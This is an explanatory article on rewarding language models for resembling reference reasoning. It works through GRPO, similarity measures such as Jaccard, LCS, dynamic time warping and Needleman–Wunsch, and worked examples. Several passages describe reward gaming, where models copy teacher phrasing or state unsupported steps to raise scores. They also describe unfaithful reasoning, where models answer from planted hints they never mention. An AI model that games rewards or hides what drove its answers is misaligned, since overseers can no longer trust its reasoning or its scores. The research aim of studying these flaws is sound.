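# Rewarding reasoning for resembling a reference: methods, results and the risk of plausible but invalid reasoning

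## What a reasoning-similarity reward is and what it is meant to fix

A reasoning-similarity reward is a score for training language models that rises as a model's reasoning becomes more similar to a worked solution from a person or a stronger model. The text the model writes between the question and the final answer is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and the worked solution is called the reference rationale. Researchers hope that a model rewarded for resembling good reasoning will learn to reason well. Most of the work dates from 2025 and 2026 and uses small models with public weights, mostly on mathematics.

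Suppose a question asks how much change Mia gets from a 20-euro note after buying four pens at 3 euros each. The reference rationale reads: "Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 euros. The change is 20 − 12 = 8 euros." One model answer reads: "Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 14 euros. The change is 20 − 14 = 8 euros." Another reads: "Paying for one pen at a time leaves 17, 14, 11 and then 8 euros." Both model answers reach 8, but the first does so through two wrong calculations whose errors cancel out, while the second reasons correctly.

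One of the simplest similarity measures, the Jaccard index, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two together. If numbers and symbols count as words, the first answer shares 14 of 16 with the reference and scores 0.88. The second shares only "8" and "euros", 2 of 28, and scores 0.07. This is a harsh example, and more sophisticated measures would narrow the gap, but the Jaccard index measures only word overlap and doesn't take into account whether an answer is true.

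### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several complete responses to a question, called rollouts. A reward function gives each rollout a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that text from high-scoring rollouts becomes more probable and text from low-scoring ones less so.

Much of this research uses an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the average of the group as the yardstick. A rollout with reward r gets the advantage

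A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

When the reward is a single number per rollout, every token (a word or piece of a word) gets the same advantage. Other terms in the objective limit the size of each update and keep the model close to a reference copy of itself.

Hugging Face's course documentation gives an example with eight rollouts, four right (reward 1) and four wrong (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.53, so right answers get an advantage of +0.94 and wrong ones −0.94. Right answers get a larger advantage when they are rarer. For rewards with only two values, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of a right answer as the square root of the ratio of wrong to right rollouts. One success in eight therefore has an advantage of about 2.65, compared with 1 when half the group succeeds (the course gets 0.94 because it uses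 a slightly different standard deviation). If that one success was a lucky guess, training reinforces the guess more strongly than it would a right answer in a group with more successes.

If the two pen answers form a group of their own, a reward for the right final answer gives both of them 1, so neither differs from the mean and the model learns nothing. The word-overlap reward gives 0.88 to the answer with false arithmetic and 0.07 to the one with a sound method. GRPO turns these scores into +1 and −1, which makes the false arithmetic more probable and the sound method less. In a group of two, a gap of 0.02 would have had the same effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale.

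### What a reward for the right answer leaves out

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. It is easy to compute and hard to dispute, and it has become the standard reward for mathematics and code. Its first weakness is that it gives no training signal when every rollout in a group is right or every one is wrong, because all the advantages are then zero.

This happens often. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, logged a GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition problems, with eight rollouts per question. All the rewards in a group were identical in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps, and the share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that checkpoints with more all-wrong problems also performed worse, but weaker models would get more problems all wrong anyway. The usual remedy is to discard groups with identical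 rewards and sample again, which takes more computation and drops the hardest problems from training. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, target these problems, which a small model almost never solves, however many attempts it gets.

A graded reward can provide a training signal even when every rollout is wrong. If four wrong rollouts have similarity scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their outcome advantages are all zero, but their similarity advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training therefore moves toward the rollout most similar to the reference. Whether this improves the model's reasoning depends on why that rollout was the most similar.

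The other weakness of an outcome reward is that it doesn't depend on how the model reached the answer. Yu and colleagues sampled responses to 500 MATH problems and had a language model judge each step without seeing whether the final answer was right. They found that 6.6% of the steps in correct responses were wrong but got positive advantages, while 51.5% of the steps in incorrect responses were right but got negative advantages. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) puts the figures at 18.2% and 49.9% for 1,000 solutions by a different model on different problems. The share of wrong steps in correct solutions differs between the studies, but both found that about half the steps in incorrect solutions were right.

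The problem looks larger when whole solutions are counted. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, call a rollout "flawed positive" if its answer is right but at least one of its steps is logically invalid. Across three models, 20% to 40% of correct rollouts were flawed, as judged by another model. As one 7-billion-parameter model trained with an outcome reward, its accuracy climbed while the flawed share stayed near 30%. The share can reach 51.8% on olympiad-level problems, according to a benchmark result cited by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model was asked about the forces between pairs of magnets. It misread two facing south poles as a north facing a south, concluded that they attract, and still chose the right option.

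Ding and colleagues found that rewarding these flawed positives speeds up early learning, when the model cannot yet produce a fully correct solution, but slows it later. An outcome reward does not indicate when this shift happens.

A process reward depends on the reasoning steps, either alone or together with the final answer. Some process rewards come from a separate model trained to grade steps, and training it may require expensive human labels. A similarity reward is cheaper because it uses a reference rationale instead of those labels.

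### Copying the reference instead

Supervised fine-tuning was already a way to train models on worked solutions. Given a question x and its reference solution y\*, it adjusts the model to make that exact text more probable, token by token. It minimizes −log π(y\* | x), where π(y\* | x) is the probability the model gives to the reference given the question.

On hard problems, this can make a model worse. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 difficult questions with full reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Its average score on four competition-level benchmarks fell from 24.6 to 16.6. In *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), training on 100,000 examples raised one mathematics model's average score from 21.25 to 23.62 but lowered its score on AIME 2024, a hard high-school competition, from 6.68 to 2.48.

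Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to a reward implicit in the method. They rewrite the fine-tuning update as reinforcement learning on the model's own samples. In this form, each sample earns a reward of 1 if it exactly copies the reference and 0 otherwise, with a weight of 1/π, the inverse of the probability the model assigns to that text. If the model assigns the reference a probability of one in a million, the weight is a million. The weighted reward is therefore almost always zero, and very large when it is not. *GFT* (2026) arrives at the same equivalence.

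Fine-tuning can then be seen as the strictest similarity reward. Newer rewards relax it by giving partial credit for partial resemblance and by scoring text that the model wrote itself. Wu and colleagues addressed the same problem without relaxing the match. They multiplied each token's loss by that token's probability to cancel the extreme weights, which brought the same model's average to 37.15.

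### What gets compared

A similarity reward can apply to the whole trace at once. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) tried this on medical reasoning, using the Jaccard index with a penalty for repetition. This kind of comparison gives wording and filler as much weight as substance. According to the paper, it encourages a model to mention the right clinical entities but does not verify the logic connecting them. The Jaccard reward was less effective than one built from paths in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts.

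Step-level comparison first splits the rollout and the reference into steps. *DRT* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, uses a large judge model to match the steps of the rollout to those of the reference, and part of its reward is the share of reference steps matched. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining*, replace each step with one of 20 labels, such as "apply theorem" or "simplify expression", and compare the resulting sequence with that of a teacher, the stronger model that supplies the reference. If the score depends only on the labels, an incorrect simplification gets the same score as a correct one.

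Deng and colleagues apply the reward to even less text. Their model writes a private monologue and then chooses an action, such as one algebraic manipulation or one command in a code repository, and the reward compares only the action with the expert's. This lets the model think in its own style but leaves the monologue unchecked.

### Valid, plausible and faithful reasoning

A trace can be good in several ways, and a reward for one of them does not automatically buy the others. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call a trace valid when each step is correct under the rules of its subject and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Plausibility is the appearance of coherence and logical consistency, whether or not the reasoning is valid, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025)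 defines it. The audience may be a reader or a metric. A faithful trace reflects what the model actually relied on to reach its answer. (Many authors also use "faithful" for text that agrees with the question and the earlier steps, a different property and closer to validity.)

Plausible reasoning can be invalid. If a = b, then a² = ab, so a² − b² = ab − b², and factoring gives (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancelling (a − b) gives a + b = b. Each line looks like school algebra, but the last step divides by a − b, which is zero. Conversely, the pen-by-pen subtraction is valid but gets a very low score from a word-overlap metric.

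Valid reasoning can be unfaithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted a hint in the question, and models frequently answered from the hint without mentioning it in the trace. If such a model writes a valid derivation of the hinted answer, the derivation is still unfaithful because it did not produce the answer.

Faithful reasoning can also be invalid. For example, a model might calculate the area of a triangle as base times height, multiply 6 by 4 and answer 24. If it writes down these steps, its reasoning is faithful because it shows how the model got the answer, but invalid because the formula is wrong.

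Validity and faithfulness need different tests. For validity, Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks wherever the subject allows them, such as redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, and they treat a model's judgment as weaker evidence. For faithfulness, they suggest changing a step that should affect the answer and seeing whether the answer changes. Comparing the reasoning with a reference measures how close it is to one good solution, out of the many that most problems have, and doesn't test either property.

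Closeness may still be a useful proxy. Lee and colleagues scored solutions by four models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, against reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. For every model, solutions with correct answers were closer to the reference, by a margin far beyond chance. But the check concerned correct answers rather than valid steps, and this kind of correlation can weaken once models are trained to raise the score. A student model can raise its similarity by reasoning better, but also by copying the teacher's phrases, making the expected moves in the expected order, or stating the expected intermediate result without support. These last three are gaming, which means raising a reward in a way that does not serve its purpose. A reward based only on resemblance gives them the same credit as better reasoning for the same gain in similarity.

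This concern predates reasoning models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) concluded that training a text generator to explain a model's decisions by imitating human explanations favors plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Lee and colleagues similarly question whether higher scores on earlier rewards for reasoning quality reflect better logic or "mere over-optimization of surrogate metrics", a doubt that also applies to their own reward.

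## How the similarity between two reasoning traces is computed

To compute a similarity reward, existing methods split both traces into units, such as words, sentences or formulas. They pair units of one trace with units of the other and convert the pairing into a score, usually between 0 and 1. Most of the pairing algorithms are decades older than language models. Programmers used them to compare files, engineers to recognize speech and biologists to compare DNA.

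To illustrate the pairing, suppose a reference has five steps, 1 2 3 X Y, and a rollout has seven, X Y 1 a 2 b 3. The rollout contains every reference step, but it begins with the last two and adds two new steps, a and b.

### Set overlap

The Jaccard index treats each trace as a set and divides the number of distinct units the two traces share by the total number of distinct units across both. In the example, 5 of 7 distinct units appear in both traces, so the index is 0.71. Shuffling the steps of the rollout, or writing one of them ten times, does not change the score.

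The order of steps in a derivation usually matters. If a student solves one equation for x and then substitutes the value into another, reversing the steps would mean using the value before finding it. Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) therefore rejected the Jaccard index, which ignores order, and chose a measure that depends on order for *SPEAR*, a method for training small models on a stronger model's reasoning.

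### Block matching

Deng and colleagues reward a model for how closely each of its steps matches an expert's. They compare the steps with SequenceMatcher, an order-sensitive comparison tool in Python's standard library. The model is given the problem and the expert's earlier steps, and generates the next one. This is compared with the expert's step at the same position, so SequenceMatcher only has to match the text within those two steps. A response in the wrong format receives a reward of −1.

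According to the Python documentation's *difflib* page, the tool works like this:

1. Find the longest unbroken run of elements that occurs in both sequences. If several runs are equally long, take the one that starts earliest in the first sequence.
2. Repeat the search in the parts to the left of that run, and again in the parts to its right, until nothing more matches.
3. Add up the lengths of all the runs to get M, and divide by the combined length T of the two sequences:

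score = 2M / T

In the second sentence of the pen solution, the reference has "The change is 20 − 12 = 8 euros" and the flawed answer has "The change is 20 − 14 = 8 euros". If the elements are words and symbols, each sentence has nine. The longest common run is "The change is 20 −", with five elements. Nothing comes before it, and the longest common run after it is "= 8 euros", with three. So M = 8, T = 18 and the score is 0.89. If the program passes the sentences as plain strings, the elements are single characters and the score is higher. The documentation's rule of thumb is that a score above 0.6 means a close match.

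On the symbol strings, the longest common run is X Y, which is at the end of the reference and the beginning of the rollout. Nothing comes before it in the rollout and nothing comes after it in the reference, so the search stops. M is 2, T is 12 and the score is 4/12, or 0.33. The symbols 1, 2 and 3 also appear in the same order in both sequences, but they go unmatched because the algorithm matches the longest run first. The documentation presents this as a deliberate choice. The method doesn't find the smallest set of edits between two texts, but its matches tend to "look right" to people.

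The tie-breaking rule makes the score depend on which sequence comes first. Comparing "tide" with "diet" gives 0.25, but the reverse gives 0.5. The words share no run longer than one letter, so with "tide" first, the algorithm matches the t, which is the last letter of "diet", and has nothing left to match. With "diet" first, it matches the d and then the e.

Another default setting affects long steps. When the second sequence has at least 200 elements, the tool treats an element as junk if its repeats make up more than 1% of that sequence. Junk elements can extend a match but cannot start one. If the elements are characters, most of the common letters exceed that limit, so matches in a step of a few hundred characters have to start from rarer characters. Programmers can switch this setting off.

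### Longest common subsequence

A subsequence keeps the order of a sequence but may leave elements out, so 1 2 3 is a subsequence of X Y 1 a 2 b 3. The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two traces is the longest list of units that occurs in both in the same order, with or without gaps.

The algorithm finds its length by filling in a table. Let L(i, j) be the length of the LCS of the first i units of one trace and the first j units of the other. If either number is zero, L is zero. Otherwise:

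- if unit i of the one equals unit j of the other, L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1
- if not, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1)

For the two example strings, with the reference down the side and the rollout across the top, the table comes out as follows.

| | X | Y | 1 | a | 2 | b | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **2** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
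| **3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **X** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Y** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the row and column for 3, the two units are equal, so the cell is 3, one more than the 2 in its upper-left neighbor. The bottom-right cell gives the LCS length for the full strings, which is 3. Because the table keeps the best result for every pair of beginnings, an early match on X Y doesn't stop the algorithm from finding 1 2 3.

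Li and colleagues convert the length into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 2 · LCS / (length of rollout + length of reference)

Here the formula gives 6/12, or 0.5, compared with 0.33 from block matching. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the rollout's units that match, 3/7, and recall is the share of the reference's units that match, 3/5. Li and colleagues use a three-step reference, a₁ a₂ a₃, to show why they need both.

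| Rollout | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ a₂ a₃ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| a₁ | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| a₁ x a₂ y a₃ z | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| a₁ a₂ x | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Precision alone would give a perfect score to a rollout that stops after one matching step, and recall alone would give a perfect score to a rollout that includes all three reference steps plus any amount of other material.

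The plain LCS requires identical units. A soft LCS relaxes this by adding a weight between 0 and 1 for a partial match, where the plain version adds 1 or nothing. *PROGRM* (2025) uses one to compare the actions of agents that operate a phone app. Two agents may both search for the same article but type different words, and a soft match can still give them some credit. The resulting similarity has a different denominator:

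similarity = soft LCS / length of the shorter trajectory

By this measure, a one-step trajectory that matches the first step of a three-step one scores 1, whereas the formula of Li and colleagues gives 0.5. The measures differ because *PROGRM* uses similarity to sort successful trajectories into groups that follow the same plan, not to reward agents directly. It then extracts the steps common to each group as a "recipe". An agent that has reached the third step of a five-step recipe is labelled as having made 60% progress, and *PROGRM* uses these labels to train a separate reward model.

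### Dynamic time warping

Whole sentences are rarely identical, even when they make the same point, so Gulluk and Gevaert (2026), in *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision*, compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence, and sentences used in similar ways have embeddings that lie close together. Their model answers questions about medical images, and a small off-the-shelf network converts each reasoning step and the final answer into an embedding. Each trace becomes a sequence of points, and the method measures the distance between points instead of checking for exact matches.

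Dynamic time warping, or DTW, pairs up the two sequences while letting either one dwell on a point for longer than the other. It looks for the cheapest path through all possible pairs, under three rules:

- The path starts with the first step of both traces and ends with the last step of both.
- It never goes backward in either trace.
- Each move advances by one step in the rollout, in the reference or in both.

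Every pair on the path costs the distance d between its two embeddings. The cheapest way to reach the pair (i, j) then costs

D(i, j) = d(i, j) + the smallest of D(i−1, j−1), D(i−1, j) and D(i, j−1)

Suppose the reference has three steps and a rollout has four, because the rollout splits the reference's middle step across two sentences. The table gives a made-up distance for each pair of steps, followed in brackets by the lowest total distance up to that point.

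| | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Reference 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rollout 1** | 0.2 (0.2) | 1.1 (1.3) | 1.3 (2.6) |
| **Rollout 2** | 1.0 (1.2) | 0.4 (0.6) | 1.2 (1.8) |
| **Rollout 3** | 1.1 (2.3) | 0.3 (0.9) | 1.0 (1.6) |
| **Rollout 4** | 1.3 (3.6) | 1.2 (2.1) | 0.1 (1.0) |

The cheapest path pairs rollout step 1 with reference step 1, rollout steps 2 and 3 both with reference step 2, and rollout step 4 with reference step 3. Its cost is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0. Gulluk and Gevaert divide this by the number of reference steps and turn the distance into a reward:

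reward = exp(−D / number of reference steps)

In the example, the reward is exp(−1.0/3), or about 0.72. Identical traces have a distance of zero and get a reward of 1, and the reward falls toward zero as the distance grows.

DTW cannot skip a step, so it pairs every sentence in the rollout with a reference step, even a sentence that corresponds to nothing in the reference, and adds the distance between them to the total. Since the divisor counts only the reference steps, each extra sentence lowers the reward unless its embedding is identical to that of the step it is paired with. A rollout that spreads one reference step over several sentences loses little if their embeddings are all close to that step's.

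If the units are numbers that repeat exactly, the extra length can cost nothing. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, ran into this problem when they trained a model to imitate customers in service chats. Each turn carries a score for how strongly the customer intends to go ahead, and the reward compares the sequence of scores with that of a real customer. A simulated customer with the scores 1 1 1 2 2 3 3 has a DTW distance of zero from a real one with 1 2 3, although the conversation is more than twice as long. Chen and colleagues therefore add a length penalty:

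reward = η · exp(−α · (D + β · difference in length) / reference length)

The constants α and β set how sharply the reward falls and how much the length counts. With both at 1, the example's reward is exp(−4/3), or about 0.26, before it is multiplied by η, a factor between 0 and 1 that lowers the reward for sequences of scores that hardly change. Chen and colleagues also reuse the path to calculate each simulated turn's average distance from the real turns paired with it. These averages show at which turns the two conversations differ, which the total alone doesn't show.

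### Needleman–Wunsch alignment

The Needleman–Wunsch algorithm comes from biology, where researchers use it to align DNA and protein sequences. It pairs units one to one but can leave some unpaired, and it applies a penalty for each gap. In an appendix, Gulluk and Gevaert adapt it to reasoning traces as an alternative to DTW.

The first version does not penalize gaps. The best score W(k, l) for the first k units of one trace and the first l units of the other is the largest of W(k−1, l), W(k, l−1) and W(k−1, l−1) + δ, where δ is the similarity of the two current units. If δ is 1 for identical units and 0 for all others, this is the longest common subsequence (LCS) recurrence. With graded values of δ, it is a soft LCS.

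For the reward, they make two changes. The first is to the similarity, which they measure as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The cosine is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Subtracting a mismatch penalty when the cosine falls below a threshold discourages the algorithm from pairing unrelated sentences just to avoid a gap.

The second change is a penalty for gaps. Opening a gap lowers the score more than extending one, so three consecutive missing steps lower it less than three missing steps in different places. The penalty depends on whether the alignment is already inside a gap, so the algorithm keeps three tables instead of one. Let s(i, j) be the adjusted similarity, and let o and e be the penalties for opening and extending a gap, both negative.

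- M(i, j) is the best score that ends with a pair: s(i, j) plus the largest of M, X and Y at (i−1, j−1).
- X(i, j) is the best score that ends with a reference step left over: the largest of M(i, j−1) + o, X(i, j−1) + e and Y(i, j−1) + o.
- Y(i, j) is the best score that ends with a rollout step left over: the largest of M(i−1, j) + o, Y(i−1, j) + e and X(i−1, j) + o.

The earlier example shows how this differs from DTW. If the embeddings have length 1, a distance d corresponds to a cosine of 1 − d²/2, so the four close pairs have cosines of 0.98, 0.92, 0.955 and 0.995. The rollout has one more step than the reference, so at least one rollout step must stay unmatched. With an opening penalty of −0.5, leaving out rollout step 2 gives 0.98 + 0.955 + 0.995 − 0.5 = 2.43, and leaving out step 3 gives 2.395, so the algorithm drops step 2. If there were a second extra sentence next to it, leaving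 that out too would add only the extension penalty, say −0.1.

When a rollout splits one reference step into two sentences, DTW matches both to that step, while Needleman–Wunsch matches only one and leaves the other unmatched. Splitting steps therefore lowers a rollout's score more under Needleman–Wunsch, as does merging several reference steps into one sentence.

The definition does not specify the threshold, the penalties or how the total is scaled. Scaling matters because an unscaled total grows with the number of steps. A perfect match scores 3 on a three-step reference and 10 on a ten-step one, and either score would outweigh a reward of 1 for the correct answer.

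### Conformance checking

Lee and colleagues took their method from process mining, the study of how organizations carry out procedures such as approving a loan. Process miners check how well a record of what happened matches a chart of the permitted sequences of activities. Lee and colleagues treat a reasoning trace as such a record.

A language model first gives each line of the trace one of the 20 activity labels. The prompt does not allow new labels. The Inductive Miner algorithm then turns the rollout's labels into a process model, a chart of the orders in which the activities may occur. Finally, a search finds the route through this chart closest to the teacher's sequence of labels.

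The search counts moves. If the teacher's trace and the route take the same activity, the move costs nothing. If only one of them takes an activity, the move costs 1. Suppose the teacher's labels are A D B E G, an example from Lee and colleagues, and the rollout's are A B D E G. One of the best alignments is this:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Teacher** | A | D | B | – | E | G |
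| **Rollout** | A | – | B | D | E | G |

Two moves cost 1 each, so the total is 2. Fitness compares this total with the worst case, in which the two sequences share nothing and every activity costs 1:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment) / (worst-case cost)

The worst case here is 5 + 5 = 10, so the fitness is 0.8. The longest common subsequence is A B E G (or A D E G), which has length 4, so the LCS score is also 2 · 4/10 = 0.8.

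The two measures agree whenever the rollout repeats no activity, because the Inductive Miner then produces a chart with a single route, the rollout's own sequence. Units in the LCS match without penalty, and every other unit in either trace adds a penalty of 1. The best alignment therefore has a penalty equal to the total length of the two traces minus 2 · LCS. The worst-case penalty is the total length, so fitness is 2 · LCS / (total length).

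Repeated steps change this because the miner treats them as a loop. It turns the rollout A B C B D into a chart where C can lead back to B any number of times, including zero, so the chart also permits A B D. If the teacher's trace is A B D, the fitness is a perfect 1, even though the rollout contains two steps that the teacher's trace lacks. The LCS score for the same pair is 6/8, or 0.75.

To balance fitness, the reward also includes precision, which falls when the chart allows activities that the teacher doesn't take. Precision is the number of activities the teacher takes next divided by the number the chart allows next, averaged over every point in the teacher's trace. In the example, the chart allows only A at the start, only B after A, and both C and D after B, so the precision is (1 + 1 + ½)/3, or 0.83. The reward is the harmonic mean of fitness and precision, here 0.91. A chart without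 loops or choices always allows exactly one next activity, so for A B D E G the precision is 1 and the reward rises from 0.8 to 0.89.

Real traces can loop much more than this. Lee and colleagues give an example from a competition problem, where the response has a fitness of 0.78 but a precision of only 0.20, which lowers the reward to 0.32.

### One recursion behind most of the methods

The table-filling methods are closely related, and *Interpreting Dolphin Vocal Sequences via Multiple Sequence Alignment* (Kohlsdorf, Herzing and Starner, 2026) writes three of them as a single recursion. Each cell holds the best total reachable by three possible moves. A move from the upper-left neighbor pairs two units, while a move from the neighbor above or to the left advances in one sequence only. The methods differ in how much each move adds to the total and in whether the best total is the smallest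 or the largest.

Their three methods are dynamic time warping (DTW), Needleman–Wunsch and the Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The longest common subsequence (LCS) and the alignment used to compute fitness follow the same scheme.

| Method | Best total | Pairing two units | Advancing in one trace only |
|---|---|---|---|
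| Levenshtein | smallest | 0 if identical, otherwise 1 | 1 |
| DTW | smallest | their distance | their distance |
| Needleman–Wunsch | largest | their similarity | gap penalty |
| LCS | largest | 1 if identical, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Fitness, no repeated activity | smallest | 0 if identical, otherwise forbidden | 1 |

Separate penalties for opening and extending a gap refine the Needleman–Wunsch row. The Jaccard index and block matching do not fit the scheme, because the Jaccard index ignores order and block matching fixes the longest matching run before matching the rest.

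On the same symbols, the scores often lie close together:

| Rollout and reference | Jaccard | Block matching | LCS | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X Y 1 a 2 b 3 and 1 2 3 X Y | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A B D E G and A D B E G | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A B C B D and A B D | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The choice of units can matter far more than the choice of algorithm.

### What counts as a unit

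The flawed pen answer's similarity score can range from 0 to 1 depending on the units compared. With words as the units, its Jaccard index is 0.88. Its LCS score is 0.89, because the LCS contains 16 of the 18 words and symbols in each text. With whole equations as the units, the LCS score is 0, because the reference has "4 × 3 = 12" and "20 − 12 = 8" while the answer has "4 × 3 = 14" and "20 − 14 = 8". With activity labels as the units, the score is 1 if the labeling model gives both texts the same labels, since both apply a multiplication and then a subtraction.

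Li and colleagues extract units with fixed rules that depend on the subject. For mathematics, they use regular expressions (text search patterns) to pick out formulas between LaTeX math delimiters and explicit assignments such as "x = 5". They leave out bare numbers so that the score reflects the derivation rather than the constants in it. The valid pen-by-pen answer is a list of bare numbers, so it would yield no units. In such cases, the reward depends only on the final answer.

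For science questions, the extractor uses a grammatical parser, a program that identifies each verb's subject and object. Each unit is a verb in its dictionary form together with its object, or with its subject if it has no object. The extractor drops duplicates, so repeating a fact earns no extra reward. For everyday questions, each unit is the main noun of a phrase, together with the verb that governs it if there is one.

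In an example from chemistry, the teacher's trace yields "add methyl group", "oxidize alcohol" and "add carbon unit". The student's yields "add methyl group", "oxidize alcohol" and "remove methylene unit". Two of three units match, and the score is 4/6, or 0.67. The student calls the first reagent by another name but still gets a match, because the parser removes some differences in wording. Li and colleagues attribute the mismatch in the last unit to imprecise terminology, but removing a unit is also the opposite of adding one. Exact matching gives a mismatched unit no credit, whether the mismatch comes from a paraphrase or an error.

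Rules of this kind need little computation. The parser takes up about 12 megabytes and runs on an ordinary processor. In a test on mathematics problems, the whole reward lengthened each training step by 1.87%, from 166.6 to 169.7 seconds, while a reward model with 7 billion parameters lengthened it by 30%. The labels of Lee and colleagues require a language model to read every rollout, which takes more computation but works on free prose. Gulluk and Gevaert's method requires only a split into sentences and a small embedding network, and it scores the match between units on a continuous scale.

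### From score to reward

Most of these methods add the similarity score to other rewards. Gulluk and Gevaert and Lee and colleagues each add it at full weight to one reward for the correct answer and another for the correct format. Li and colleagues give it half the weight of the answer and pay nothing at all if the format is wrong:

reward = format (0 or 1) × (answer (0 or 1) + 0.5 × LCS score)

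A wrong answer whose units match the teacher's completely gets 0.5, and a right answer with no matching units gets 1. Deng and colleagues use no answer reward at this stage, so the reward depends only on similarity and a −1 penalty for a bad format.

The weight on the similarity reward has no effect when all rollouts in a GRPO group have the right format and are equally right or equally wrong. The rollouts then differ only in similarity, and GRPO normalizes the scale of the rewards, so a weight of 0.05 would give the same advantages as 0.5.

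## What the formulas reward, worked out on paper

Some effects of a similarity reward can be worked out from its formula without training a model. The calculations below apply published formulas to small invented examples, and are original except where a named paper supplies them. They show which of two answers gets the higher reward, but experiments are needed to measure how often a model finds that answer during training.

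### A wrong step can outscore a right one

For the equation x − 5 = 7, the reference step is "add 5 to both sides". One rollout has "subtract 5 from both sides", which gives x − 10 = 2 and does not help isolate x. Another has "x = 7 + 5", which is correct.

Each text has five units if every word and symbol counts as one. The wrong step shares "5", "both" and "sides" with the reference, in that order, so its LCS score is 2 · 3/10 = 0.6. The correct step shares only "5" and scores 2 · 1/10 = 0.2. Block matching gives the same scores, and the Jaccard index gives 0.43 and 0.11.

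A one-word mistake lowers the score less in a longer step. Replacing one word in a step of n words gives a score of (n − 1)/n, and inserting "not" gives 2n/(2n + 1). For a ten-word step, these scores are 0.90 and 0.95. A correct step worded differently from the reference gets credit only for the wording they happen to share.

Extracting formulas, as Li and colleagues do, doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose the rest of the reference contains some formulas, but never "x = 7 + 5". The wrong step contains no formula, so it adds no unit and doesn't lower the score. If the model writes the correct step between math delimiters, that step adds a unit that matches nothing in the reference, which lowers the score.

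The same thing happens with whole traces, because the score is a kind of average over steps, while validity depends on every step. Suppose the reference has six formulas. A rollout that copies five and gets the last one wrong scores 2 · 5/12 = 0.83. A rollout that reaches the right answer by a shortcut, using only two of the six, scores 2 · 2/8 = 0.50. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can give a correct alternative path too little credit.

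### Sentence embeddings and negation

Embeddings reduce the dependence on exact wording, but they tend to place a sentence close to its negation. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Human raters considered "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" almost equivalent to it. With one widely used encoder (the network that produces the embeddings), this paraphrase had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the original, while the negated original had 0.94. Of nine encoders, eight scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally.

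The example is worse than average. Cao tested whether each encoder could pick the true paraphrase over a simple negation across a larger set of sentences. The encoder that Gulluk and Gevaert use in their DTW reward, all-mpnet-base-v2, was right 71.45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On a harder test with three choices, which combines negations with antonyms, it scored 31.32%, slightly below chance. The best encoder in the study, with 7 billion parameters, scored 81.78% on that harder test.

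The problem is easy to see in long sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a sentence about grants that is more than forty words long. It reports a cosine similarity of 0.96 when "may be available" is changed to "may very well be available", and 0.98 when one of the two sentences is also negated.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a deployed filter meant to detect rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning. The filter flagged a rewrite if its cosine similarity to the original was below 0.60. It caught none of the 56 meaning-changing rewrites tested, because the lowest cosine among them was 0.832. "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug", each followed by the same condition, had a cosine of 0.9608. Changed quantities, a common kind of error in arithmetic, were among the hardest to detect. A faithful rewrite was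 closer to the original than one with a changed quantity in only 16% of comparisons in one test set and 7% in another.

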